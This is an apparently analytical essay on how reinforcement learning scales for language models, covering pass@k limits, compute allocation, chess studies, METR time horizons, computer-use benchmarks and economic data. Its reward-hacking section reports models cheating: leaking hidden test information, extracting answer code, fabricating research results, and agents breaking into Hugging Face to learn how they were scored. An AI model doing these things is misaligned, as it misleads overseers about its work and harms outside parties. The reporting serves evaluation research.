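No test can show that a success rate is exactly zero. If a model fails all n attempts, its success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Even 16,384 failures rule out only rates above about 1 in 5,500.

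Suppose a task takes six steps and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises each step to 95%, the success rate becomes 74%, so the trained model would solve most new problems of this kind on the first try. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the base model would need about 10 billion tokens for a single success. Solving a thousand such problems would take it 10 trillion, five times the estimate for all of R1's RL, and someone would still need a way to recognise the successes. RL would therefore make a large practical difference, even if one says that the base model already had the ability because it could do every step.

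For forecasting, it makes sense to call an ability new if the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts. The base model still matters, because RL with pass-or-fail rewards would almost never produce a success that rare to learn from. Developers would need partial credit, worked examples or a series of easier tasks. Pre-training therefore limits what RL can teach first, but it doesn't permanently limit what RL can teach, since each skill that a model learns can make a harder one learnable. Both sides can be partly right, as the chess models of Shen and colleagues show. RL brought out good moves that had been nearly absent, but pass@16 barely improved in the larger models.

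### What small models can show about frontier models

Wen and colleagues note that most of these studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because RL is expensive. A single small model that learns to combine skills through RL is enough to show that RL can teach this. But small studies are much weaker evidence of how often it happens in a frontier model, which starts from a stronger base model and gets far more RL on more varied tasks.

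RL should achieve more with a stronger base model, so the failures on problems that needed a different kind of solution may partly reflect the weakness of small models. They could also reflect a real limit of RL, which is the most serious possibility for anyone who expects RL to produce original science.

The leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them. Even AI-generated proofs of open problems, the most obvious candidates for new abilities, don't show how much RL added to what the base model could already do. Even if the companies allowed the test, mid-training on records of earlier models' RL would complicate it.

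## Controlled experiments on scaling reinforcement learning

Ord had to estimate the returns to RL from a few company charts. Researchers with enough chips can measure the returns directly by varying only the amount of RL compute. They use much smaller models than the leading companies, but they can see where the gains level off and what determines that level.

### ScaleRL and its S-shaped curve

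Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did the first large study of this kind, mostly at Meta. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. In most experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. After every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 other problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

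The share of correct attempts rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They described it with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

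Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, B = 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours:

- after 1,000 GPU-hours: 20 + 40/(1 + 1) = 40%
- after 10,000: 20 + 40/(1 + 0.1) = 56%
- after 100,000: 20 + 40/(1 + 0.01) = 59.6%

The first tenfold increase in compute past the midpoint adds 16 points, and the second adds only 3. A higher B means the gains occur over a smaller range of compute. Going from a quarter of the total gain to three quarters takes nine times as much compute when B = 1, but about three times as much when B = 1.92, the value for the team's standard run.

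Under Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in RL compute produces about the same gain. This is roughly true in the middle of an S-shaped curve, but gains shrink near the top, so a developer who keeps training one model on one set of problems will eventually do worse than Ord's slope predicts.

### Predicting a long run from a short one

Pre-training is predictable enough that developers can plan a large run from small ones. To test whether RL is too, Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated it to 100,000. The score stayed close to the predicted curve. The full run used as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, on faster chips. In a second test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

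The S-shaped curve predicted the ceiling better than a power law, the usual form for pre-training. When the researchers fitted both to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100% and the S-shaped curve gave 64.5%. The run levelled off at about 65%.

The test was easier than it sounds, though. According to the fitted curve, the model had made about 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% after 100,000. If the total gain was 40 points, the second half of the run would add only about 2. The experiment therefore shows that developers can predict the final score of a run whose gains have nearly levelled off. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, as they would want to when planning a huge run.

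There are also theoretical reasons to be cautious about the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an approximately S-shaped curve for a simplified case with a single training problem, and points out that the fitted ceiling may not equal the score the model would eventually reach.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a method close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. The most striking improvement came from using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. RL systems use one program to generate attempts and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The extra precision reduced this mismatch. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling a lot.

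Other choices mainly affected speed. They included how to average the loss over attempts, how to scale the advantages, and whether to reduce the number of idle chips by sending new parameters to the generating chips immediately.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the differences in the ceiling disappeared, with every version ending within the 2-point error margin they had estimated by repeating the same run three times. For example, going back to the older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about where it was. A fix that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore only speed up a good one, so I doubt that developers can keep raising the ceiling for long by improving the algorithm alone.

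Larger changes to the run did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Some of these changes give worse results early in training but better results later. If both runs start at 25%, the run with longer answers is still about 16 points behind the standard run after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the fitted curves don't cross until about 38,000. A laboratory that chose its methods from short experiments would have rejected the longer answers.

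The larger model, Scout, had the highest ceiling by a wide margin, and it passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Scout's pre-training and design also differ from the smaller model's, so size may not explain all of the difference. Still, each ceiling clearly applies to a particular model, set of problems and answer length, not to RL in general.

### Dividing compute within an RL run

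A developer with a fixed RL budget can spend it on more attempts at each problem, more problems in each update, or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these options over about 120,000 GPU-hours, using three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the budget in attempts:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

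The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best number rose to 512, and using up to 2,048 attempts brought no further gain. On problems the model initially solved at most 6% of the time, the best number levelled off sooner.

On hard problems, Cheng and colleagues got a better average score by making fewer attempts and more updates. Rare successes might seem to call for more attempts, but many of these problems were out of reach however often the model tried. Extra attempts on the hard set mostly helped the model solve new problems at least occasionally, while on the easier set they made it more reliable at problems it could already solve.

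Training on many problems at once can also make a model worse at some of them. Even on the easier set, some problems ended with a success rate near zero. More attempts per problem spread the gains more evenly. Training only on hard problems made the model lose its ability to solve easy ones, but mixing in easy problems largely prevented this.

The number of problems per update mattered much less, as long as it stayed within a moderate range. The ScaleRL team found that the split between problems and attempts also hardly mattered with the total batch size fixed, but they tested only 8 to 32 attempts per problem.

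RL can run short of problems much as pre-training can run short of text. When Cheng and colleagues cut the easier set from 6,000 problems to 500, the model overfitted with 512 attempts per problem, and 256 attempts became the best number. But RL seems to tolerate more repetition than pre-training. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites an earlier study of models with up to 14 billion parameters, in which practising the same problems up to 25 times was almost as good as having new ones. One likely reason is that the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem, so it isn't learning from identical text.

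The reward also takes compute if another model has to calculate it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided a fixed compute budget among generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. With simple rule-based rewards, the best runs used about 72% of the budget for updates. When a second model scored the reasoning, that share fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring used compute.

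The best split also seemed to depend on the test used for the finished model, but I wouldn't put much weight on that. Final accuracy ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% across reward types, and with 500 test questions, chance alone could produce differences of about 2 points.

### New problems or new kinds of task

Recent experiments with agents suggest that the variety of RL environments matters more than the number of tasks. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters gained most from additional environments, less from additional tasks within each environment, and least from additional attempts at each task. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments.

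In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained 849 models to use software tools on synthetic tasks. As the amount of training data grew, varying the tools and databases became more useful than adding tasks.

The gains from variety also diminish. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that an agent's average score on four tests rose from 18.4% without the training environments to 38.5% with almost 2,000. Performance jumped as the number went from 10 to 100 and again from 100 to 500, but the remaining environments helped less. These results are consistent with companies spending large sums on environments, and they suggest that part of the apparent ceiling on RL may come from training on too few kinds of task.

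### Scaling laws in games

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch, without language, on two video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. The best model size grew roughly with compute to the power of 0.44. With ten times as much compute, the best model would be about 2.8 times as large and train on about 3.6 times as much play, which is close to the balance between model size and text in the Chinchilla law.

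The agents' average game score was hard to predict because a small improvement in skill can suddenly unlock a large reward. The researchers instead used Elo, the rating system for chess players, to rate agents by which scored higher on the same levels. These ratings rose by about 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

They then used the trend to predict the score of a run with 100 times the compute of the largest run in the original fit. In both games, the agent scored about 80 points below the prediction. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 98 points instead of the expected 224, but part of that gap arose because the previous run had scored higher than predicted.

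The Craftax experiments also showed that progress isn't always smooth. At one level of compute, a smaller model overtook a larger one, which later regained the lead. The agents had first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. Because they replaced one skill with another, they didn't need a larger model, and the smaller one could practise more with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law will hold in every environment.

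### Varying pre-training and RL together

All the language-model experiments so far started RL from finished base models, so they can't show how much of a budget should go to pre-training. The chess study by Shen and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess.

The researchers next trained the models to reason in chess moves. For each puzzle, they sampled several possible continuations from a pre-trained model, joined them into a written search, and trained the model to write out such a search before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on puzzles that have one correct solution, giving a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

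One study ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. A model's loss after pre-training predicted its score after RL very well. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, rose from 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute to 0.99 at the highest. So RL didn't let weakly pre-trained models catch up with better pre-trained ones.

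Pre-training also affected how fast RL worked. The fitted law is:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here L is the loss after pre-training, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens, C_RL the RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at C_ref, and this score falls as the loss rises. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. That gain grew by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in pre-training text, and by less for every tenfold increase in model size.

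The straight line in this law covers only the middle of the S-shaped curve, because most of the runs were too short to level off. The 20-million-parameter runs were long enough, and their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. All ten of these runs used the same model, puzzles and RL method, so the differences in their ceilings came from pre-training, and the loss again predicted them well.

Shen and colleagues then looked for the best way to split a given total budget between the two stages. With the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. When they also used the fitted law to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% at budgets where the 680-million-parameter model was. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, because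 a fairly wide range of splits would have scored almost equally well.

If a company's total compute budget grew a hundredfold while the RL share rose from 5% to 32%, its RL compute would grow 640-fold and its pre-training compute about 72-fold. The company would appear to be shifting heavily to RL while still greatly expanding pre-training.

### What RL changed in the chess models

The best use of compute depended on whether the model had one attempt or several. RL always improved pass@1. It also raised the smallest model's pass@16, quickly at first and then slowly. In larger models, RL left pass@16 nearly flat and sometimes lowered it. More pre-training often raised pass@16 further than more RL did. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

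Because a chess position allows only a limited number of moves, the researchers could check how RL changed the probability of each one in a model with 50 million parameters. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first.

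In one hard puzzle, the pre-trained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After RL, the right move became the most likely, although another wrong move also had a large share of the probability. Gains on some puzzles and losses on others help explain why pass@16 changed so little overall.

RL also made the models' written searches broader but not deeper. The models considered more and better moves but rarely found the longer winning sequences. If that pattern holds for language models, it would be a serious limitation, because research and other long projects depend on planning many steps ahead.

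To test whether these results apply beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about a billion parameters on mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, then gave each the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Copies with a lower loss again scored higher after RL, and copies trained on more text improved faster. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't confirm the best split, but it supports the main relationship between loss and performance after RL.

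### The case for scaling both stages

Other studies find that the results of RL depend on earlier training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* found that models with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards, so a developer could use a pass@k test, which takes little compute, to decide whether RL is worth running. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of training. In that model, learning from worked examples before RL raises the level of performance that RL eventually reaches, and when this stage is short, the result depends strongly on the quality of pre-training.

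However, more pre-training doesn't always increase the gains from RL. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL helped most when the model had seen a limited number of hard problems in pre-training, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems longer than those. When pre-training had already covered much of the material, RL added little. The chess results are consistent with this, because the strongest models also gained less from RL on the easy puzzles, where they had little left to learn. Better pre-training seems to make RL more productive as long as the tasks get harder too.

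Together, these experiments count against the claim that today's base models need only more RL. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, performance levels off as RL is scaled up, and better pre-training raises the level it reaches. The results fit much better with the claim that developers should scale both pre-training and RL, with RL taking a growing share.

The experiments also suggest that RL does little to postpone a shortage of text. In the chess study, the best amount of pre-training text for a given pre-training budget stayed close to the amount the Chinchilla scaling law gives. If a developer moved 28% of a fixed budget from pre-training to RL, the text needed would fall only to √0.72, or 85%, of the original amount. If compute kept growing at its recent rate, the developer would need the original amount again within about three months.

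### The limits of exact rewards in a single domain

The chess percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier laboratory should divide its budget. Shen and colleagues warn that their numbers come from a controlled setting and are not predictions for language models. Much of what language models get from pre-training is knowledge of the world, which chess does not require, so their best RL share could be quite different.

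Even within chess, extrapolating to larger models was harder than interpolating between sizes. When the researchers left the 680-million-parameter runs out of the fit and then predicted them, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with less than 2 for each of the smaller sizes. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger than even the 680-million-parameter models. The team also measured compute in FLOP. RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so giving it 28% of the FLOP would take more than 28% of the chip time.

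ScaleRL's curve describes scores on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, and a run that combined mathematics with programming produced a predictable curve for each. But Khatri and colleagues leave open how well a model trained this way would do on other kinds of work. That may matter more for transformative AI than the ceiling on any one set of problems, since nobody can build a practice problem for every job in the economy.

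When rewards are exact, as in chess puzzles or mathematics problems with known answers, a higher reward means that the model solved more problems, apart from the occasional lucky guess. Checks on an essay, a business plan or a large piece of software are usually imperfect, so a model can earn more reward by exploiting their mistakes. Its reward could then follow a smooth, predictable curve even after its work stopped improving.

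## What systems trained with reinforcement learning can and cannot do in practice

Most paid work can't be checked exactly. A software company can automatically test whether a program runs, but nobody can write a test for whether a research plan deserves a year of effort. If the skills models learn on checkable tasks carry over to such work, better base models and more RL may be enough for transformative AI. If they don't, the same training could produce systems that are excellent at mathematics and programming but only moderately useful elsewhere.

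Systems in use are the most direct evidence on this question, but they seldom show what RL achieved by itself, because developers combine it with pre-training, long reasoning and software tools and rarely say how much each contributed.

### Solved problems and rewritten programs

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

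The same day, OpenAI released solutions to two problems. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

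No training set contained the answers to these problems, so skill has clearly carried over from easier problems to much harder ones. But proofs can still be checked, and the Hirsch result passed Lean, a program that verifies them step by step. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but they argued that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians really want, which Lean can't check for.

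Large software projects show something similar. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of that work with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

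A rewrite of a program is unusually easy to check, because an engineer can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results. Deciding what a new product should do is harder to check. Still, projects of this size must have involved many structural choices that no test covered, so models can evidently make some unchecked decisions well enough when the project as a whole can be checked.

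### Research led by AI

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). That doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, because an engineer can specify a change in detail and leave Claude only to write the code. A more useful figure is Anthropic's estimate, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

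The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what those models count as leading. The rise is harder to dismiss, provided the models applied the same standard throughout. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggested AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress.

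OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This split roughly matches the one between work that can be checked and work that can't, though OpenAI might also keep those decisions with people out of caution.

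### The length of task that AI can finish

METR has the best-known measure of how much work AI can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

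chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's "50% time horizon", and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the time the agent takes, which is usually much less than a person needs.

A model with an even chance of success on average may still do much better on some tasks than on others. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it had an even chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

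By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models, and horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

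Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same pace and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. The pace had not slowed by November. The argument about how much compute RL needs could still be right, because better base models may have offset RL's growing compute needs, and the forecast also covers 2027. At this pace, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months, or by the summer of 2028.

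The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates rather than measurements.

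A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes, so this flaw affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

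### The tasks that researchers delegate

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear criterion for success. Most real work is less well defined, and an employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the organisation to do it. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs.

In November, OpenAI published a second report on research acceleration, with results for tasks that its researchers had handed to agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A work week is 10 to 20 times as long as such a task. The Rundown AI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

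The gap looks even wider at an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. Faisal reports that the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The extrapolated horizons were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

A 16-minute horizon is consistent with OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of two to four hours, since both fit the same curve. If we treat those tasks as taking three hours, the curve has a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and a β of 0.64. Requiring 80% success cuts the horizon to about a ninth of that, or 16 minutes. Even 80% is low for unsupervised work, because an agent with an 80% chance on each of ten independent tasks would complete all ten only 11% of the time.

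The thirtyfold gap probably overstates how much worse AI is at real work, for several reasons:

- METR's human times come from people new to the project. Someone who knows the code well could be much faster, so an hour of an OpenAI researcher's work may correspond to several hours on METR's scale.
- Researchers may delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible for anyone. Critics raised this objection, and Naam added a response to it.
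- Naam compares real work with extrapolations, which could be too high. According to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's measured rate, a horizon would have grown only about 2.2-fold between June and October, so a tripled gap must partly reflect forecasts that ran ahead of METR's own results.

An older experiment by METR (2025) avoids these problems by grading the same work in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real issues from software projects, and 38% of its solutions passed the maintainers' tests. When METR reviewed a subset by hand, none was good enough to add to the project without changes. The sample was small, and far better models have since appeared, but the result shows that passing a check can be much easier than doing the whole job.

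### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving at this work, however. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". So models have improved at at least some tasks whose results can't be checked exactly. This improvement could have come from better pre-training or feedback from human raters as well as from RL with verifiable rewards. METR has too few such tasks to say how fast models are improving at them, and its researcher Matt Putz expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

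### Computer use and repeatable practice

Using ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard is a useful test because success is easy to check but progress has been slower than in mathematics or programming. Agents now do well on short tasks. According to gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people.

The same model did far worse on OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The stricter score counts only tasks where an agent passes every checkpoint, as Epoch AI explains, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The scores below come from Steel.dev for the first two models and from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* for the others.

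| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Opus 4.8 had the top score when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, and by August Opus 5 had fully completed more than twice as many tasks. With 108 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between the last two models means little, but the rise since June is real. On the tasks it failed to complete, Opus 5 still passed about 60% of the checkpoints. That partial work might help a user, or correcting the rest might take longer than starting again. Stronger models have come out since August.

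In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel explains the slow start by arguing that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a software project, but they can't all practise buying the same item on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expected rapid progress once models could program well enough to build the copies themselves.

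The improvement since June fits this explanation. The software rewrites of 2026 suggest that models can now do much of the copying, and OpenAI had already bought hundreds of mock websites for practice. OSWorld 2.0 also runs on 31 self-hosted websites that researchers can reset, so it tests computer use under the conditions where Patel would expect RL to work.

The evidence also fits other explanations. Base models improved quickly in 2026 too, and Patel mentions other obstacles, such as the scarcity of good images and video in pre-training and the large amount of context that video takes up. *OSWorld2.0* (2026) also found that agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks on their work, though they seldom struggled with basic control of the screen. More practice on copied websites might correct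 these failures, but only if the practice tasks include interruptions and missing information. A better test of Patel's idea would compare progress on websites that developers can copy with progress on systems that they can't.

No copy is possible for much other work. Patel's examples include building a business, winning a court case and running an election campaign. Results may take months or years to appear, and nobody can replay the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. This is part of Patel's case for continual learning.

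AI research is a partial exception. A choice of research direction can also take months to prove right, and a developer can't easily repeat it, yet the share of research at Anthropic that Claude led rose steeply in half a year. This suggests that what models learn from RL carries over somewhat to tasks that are hard to repeat. But people still supervised the work, and much of AI research consists of short experiments with measurable results, which are close to the tasks used in RL training.

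### Reward hacking

A model can also earn a reward by satisfying the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. RL can directly encourage this. If only one of eight attempts passes a test, and it does so by finding the hidden answers, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as an honest solution would have received. This makes the model more likely to cheat again.

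METR (2026) found that cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted such attempts:

- as failures, METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours
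- left out entirely: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours
- as successes: over 270 hours

METR considered none of these figures reliable. The lowest is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. That figure could be too low, since the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on. But the highest figure would include work the model never did.

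The problem affects more than one model. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of a METR report, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In GPT-5.6 documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results". In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

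Reward hacking matters more as tasks get longer and harder to check. A programmer can notice when a short function only imitates the expected output, but the manager of a month-long research project may have no quick way to tell a real result from an invented one. If someone has to repeat the work to be sure, the agent has saved little time. Developers can close loopholes as they find them and train against the improved checks, but this will not help with work that has no good check.

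### Effects on the economy

Economic statistics show little sign of a transformation so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market. These gains come from investment in AI and would have occurred even if the finished data centres had produced nothing useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

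Job market data are more suggestive. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly reduced hiring rather than laying people off.

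The report names AI as a possible cause, but it is hard to blame RL for all of the decline because it began 17 months before OpenAI released its preview of o1. Models at that time could do much less work by themselves. Companies may also have hired too many office workers during the pandemic, or held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do later. To separate these causes, economists would need to know whether hiring fell most for the tasks that AI can already perform.

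National statistics are also slow to reflect new models, because employers need time to reorganise work around them, and the strongest models are only weeks or months old. The figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do after several years of use.

### The distance to transformative AI

Current systems don't meet the first condition of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which is to do the work of human scientists unaided. AI has proved major theorems, but at OpenAI people still choose the research questions and judge the results, and at Anthropic people supervise the research that Claude leads.

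They also fall well short of the second condition, which is to perform most of the paid work of 2016 at about human cost. Cost may not be the main obstacle, since GitHub's $120,000 bill is far less than a software team earns in a year or two. Range and reliability are bigger problems. The best agent in August fully completed fewer than half of OSWorld 2.0's tasks. Those tasks cover only computer work, and many of the world's jobs in 2016 were manual.

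The remaining route is a technology with AI at its centre that drives a comparable transition. This is harder to judge in advance, but nothing in the US output or employment figures suggests that such a transition has begun.

AI could meet the first condition long before the second. A system that could do research unaided might help invent the methods still needed for computer use and manual work, while most employers were still using older models. GDP and employment could then look normal until quite late, so the share of research that AI leads without supervision would be a better early sign.

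## Expert disagreement over whether a further learning method is needed

AI systems in late 2026 still can't do most jobs by themselves. Some researchers expect better base models and more RL to close the gap. Others think the gap will remain until models can learn a job by doing it, as people do. That would require continual learning, because most models stop changing after release. It would also require much better sample efficiency, because a single workplace offers far fewer examples than a training run.

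### The case for learning on the job

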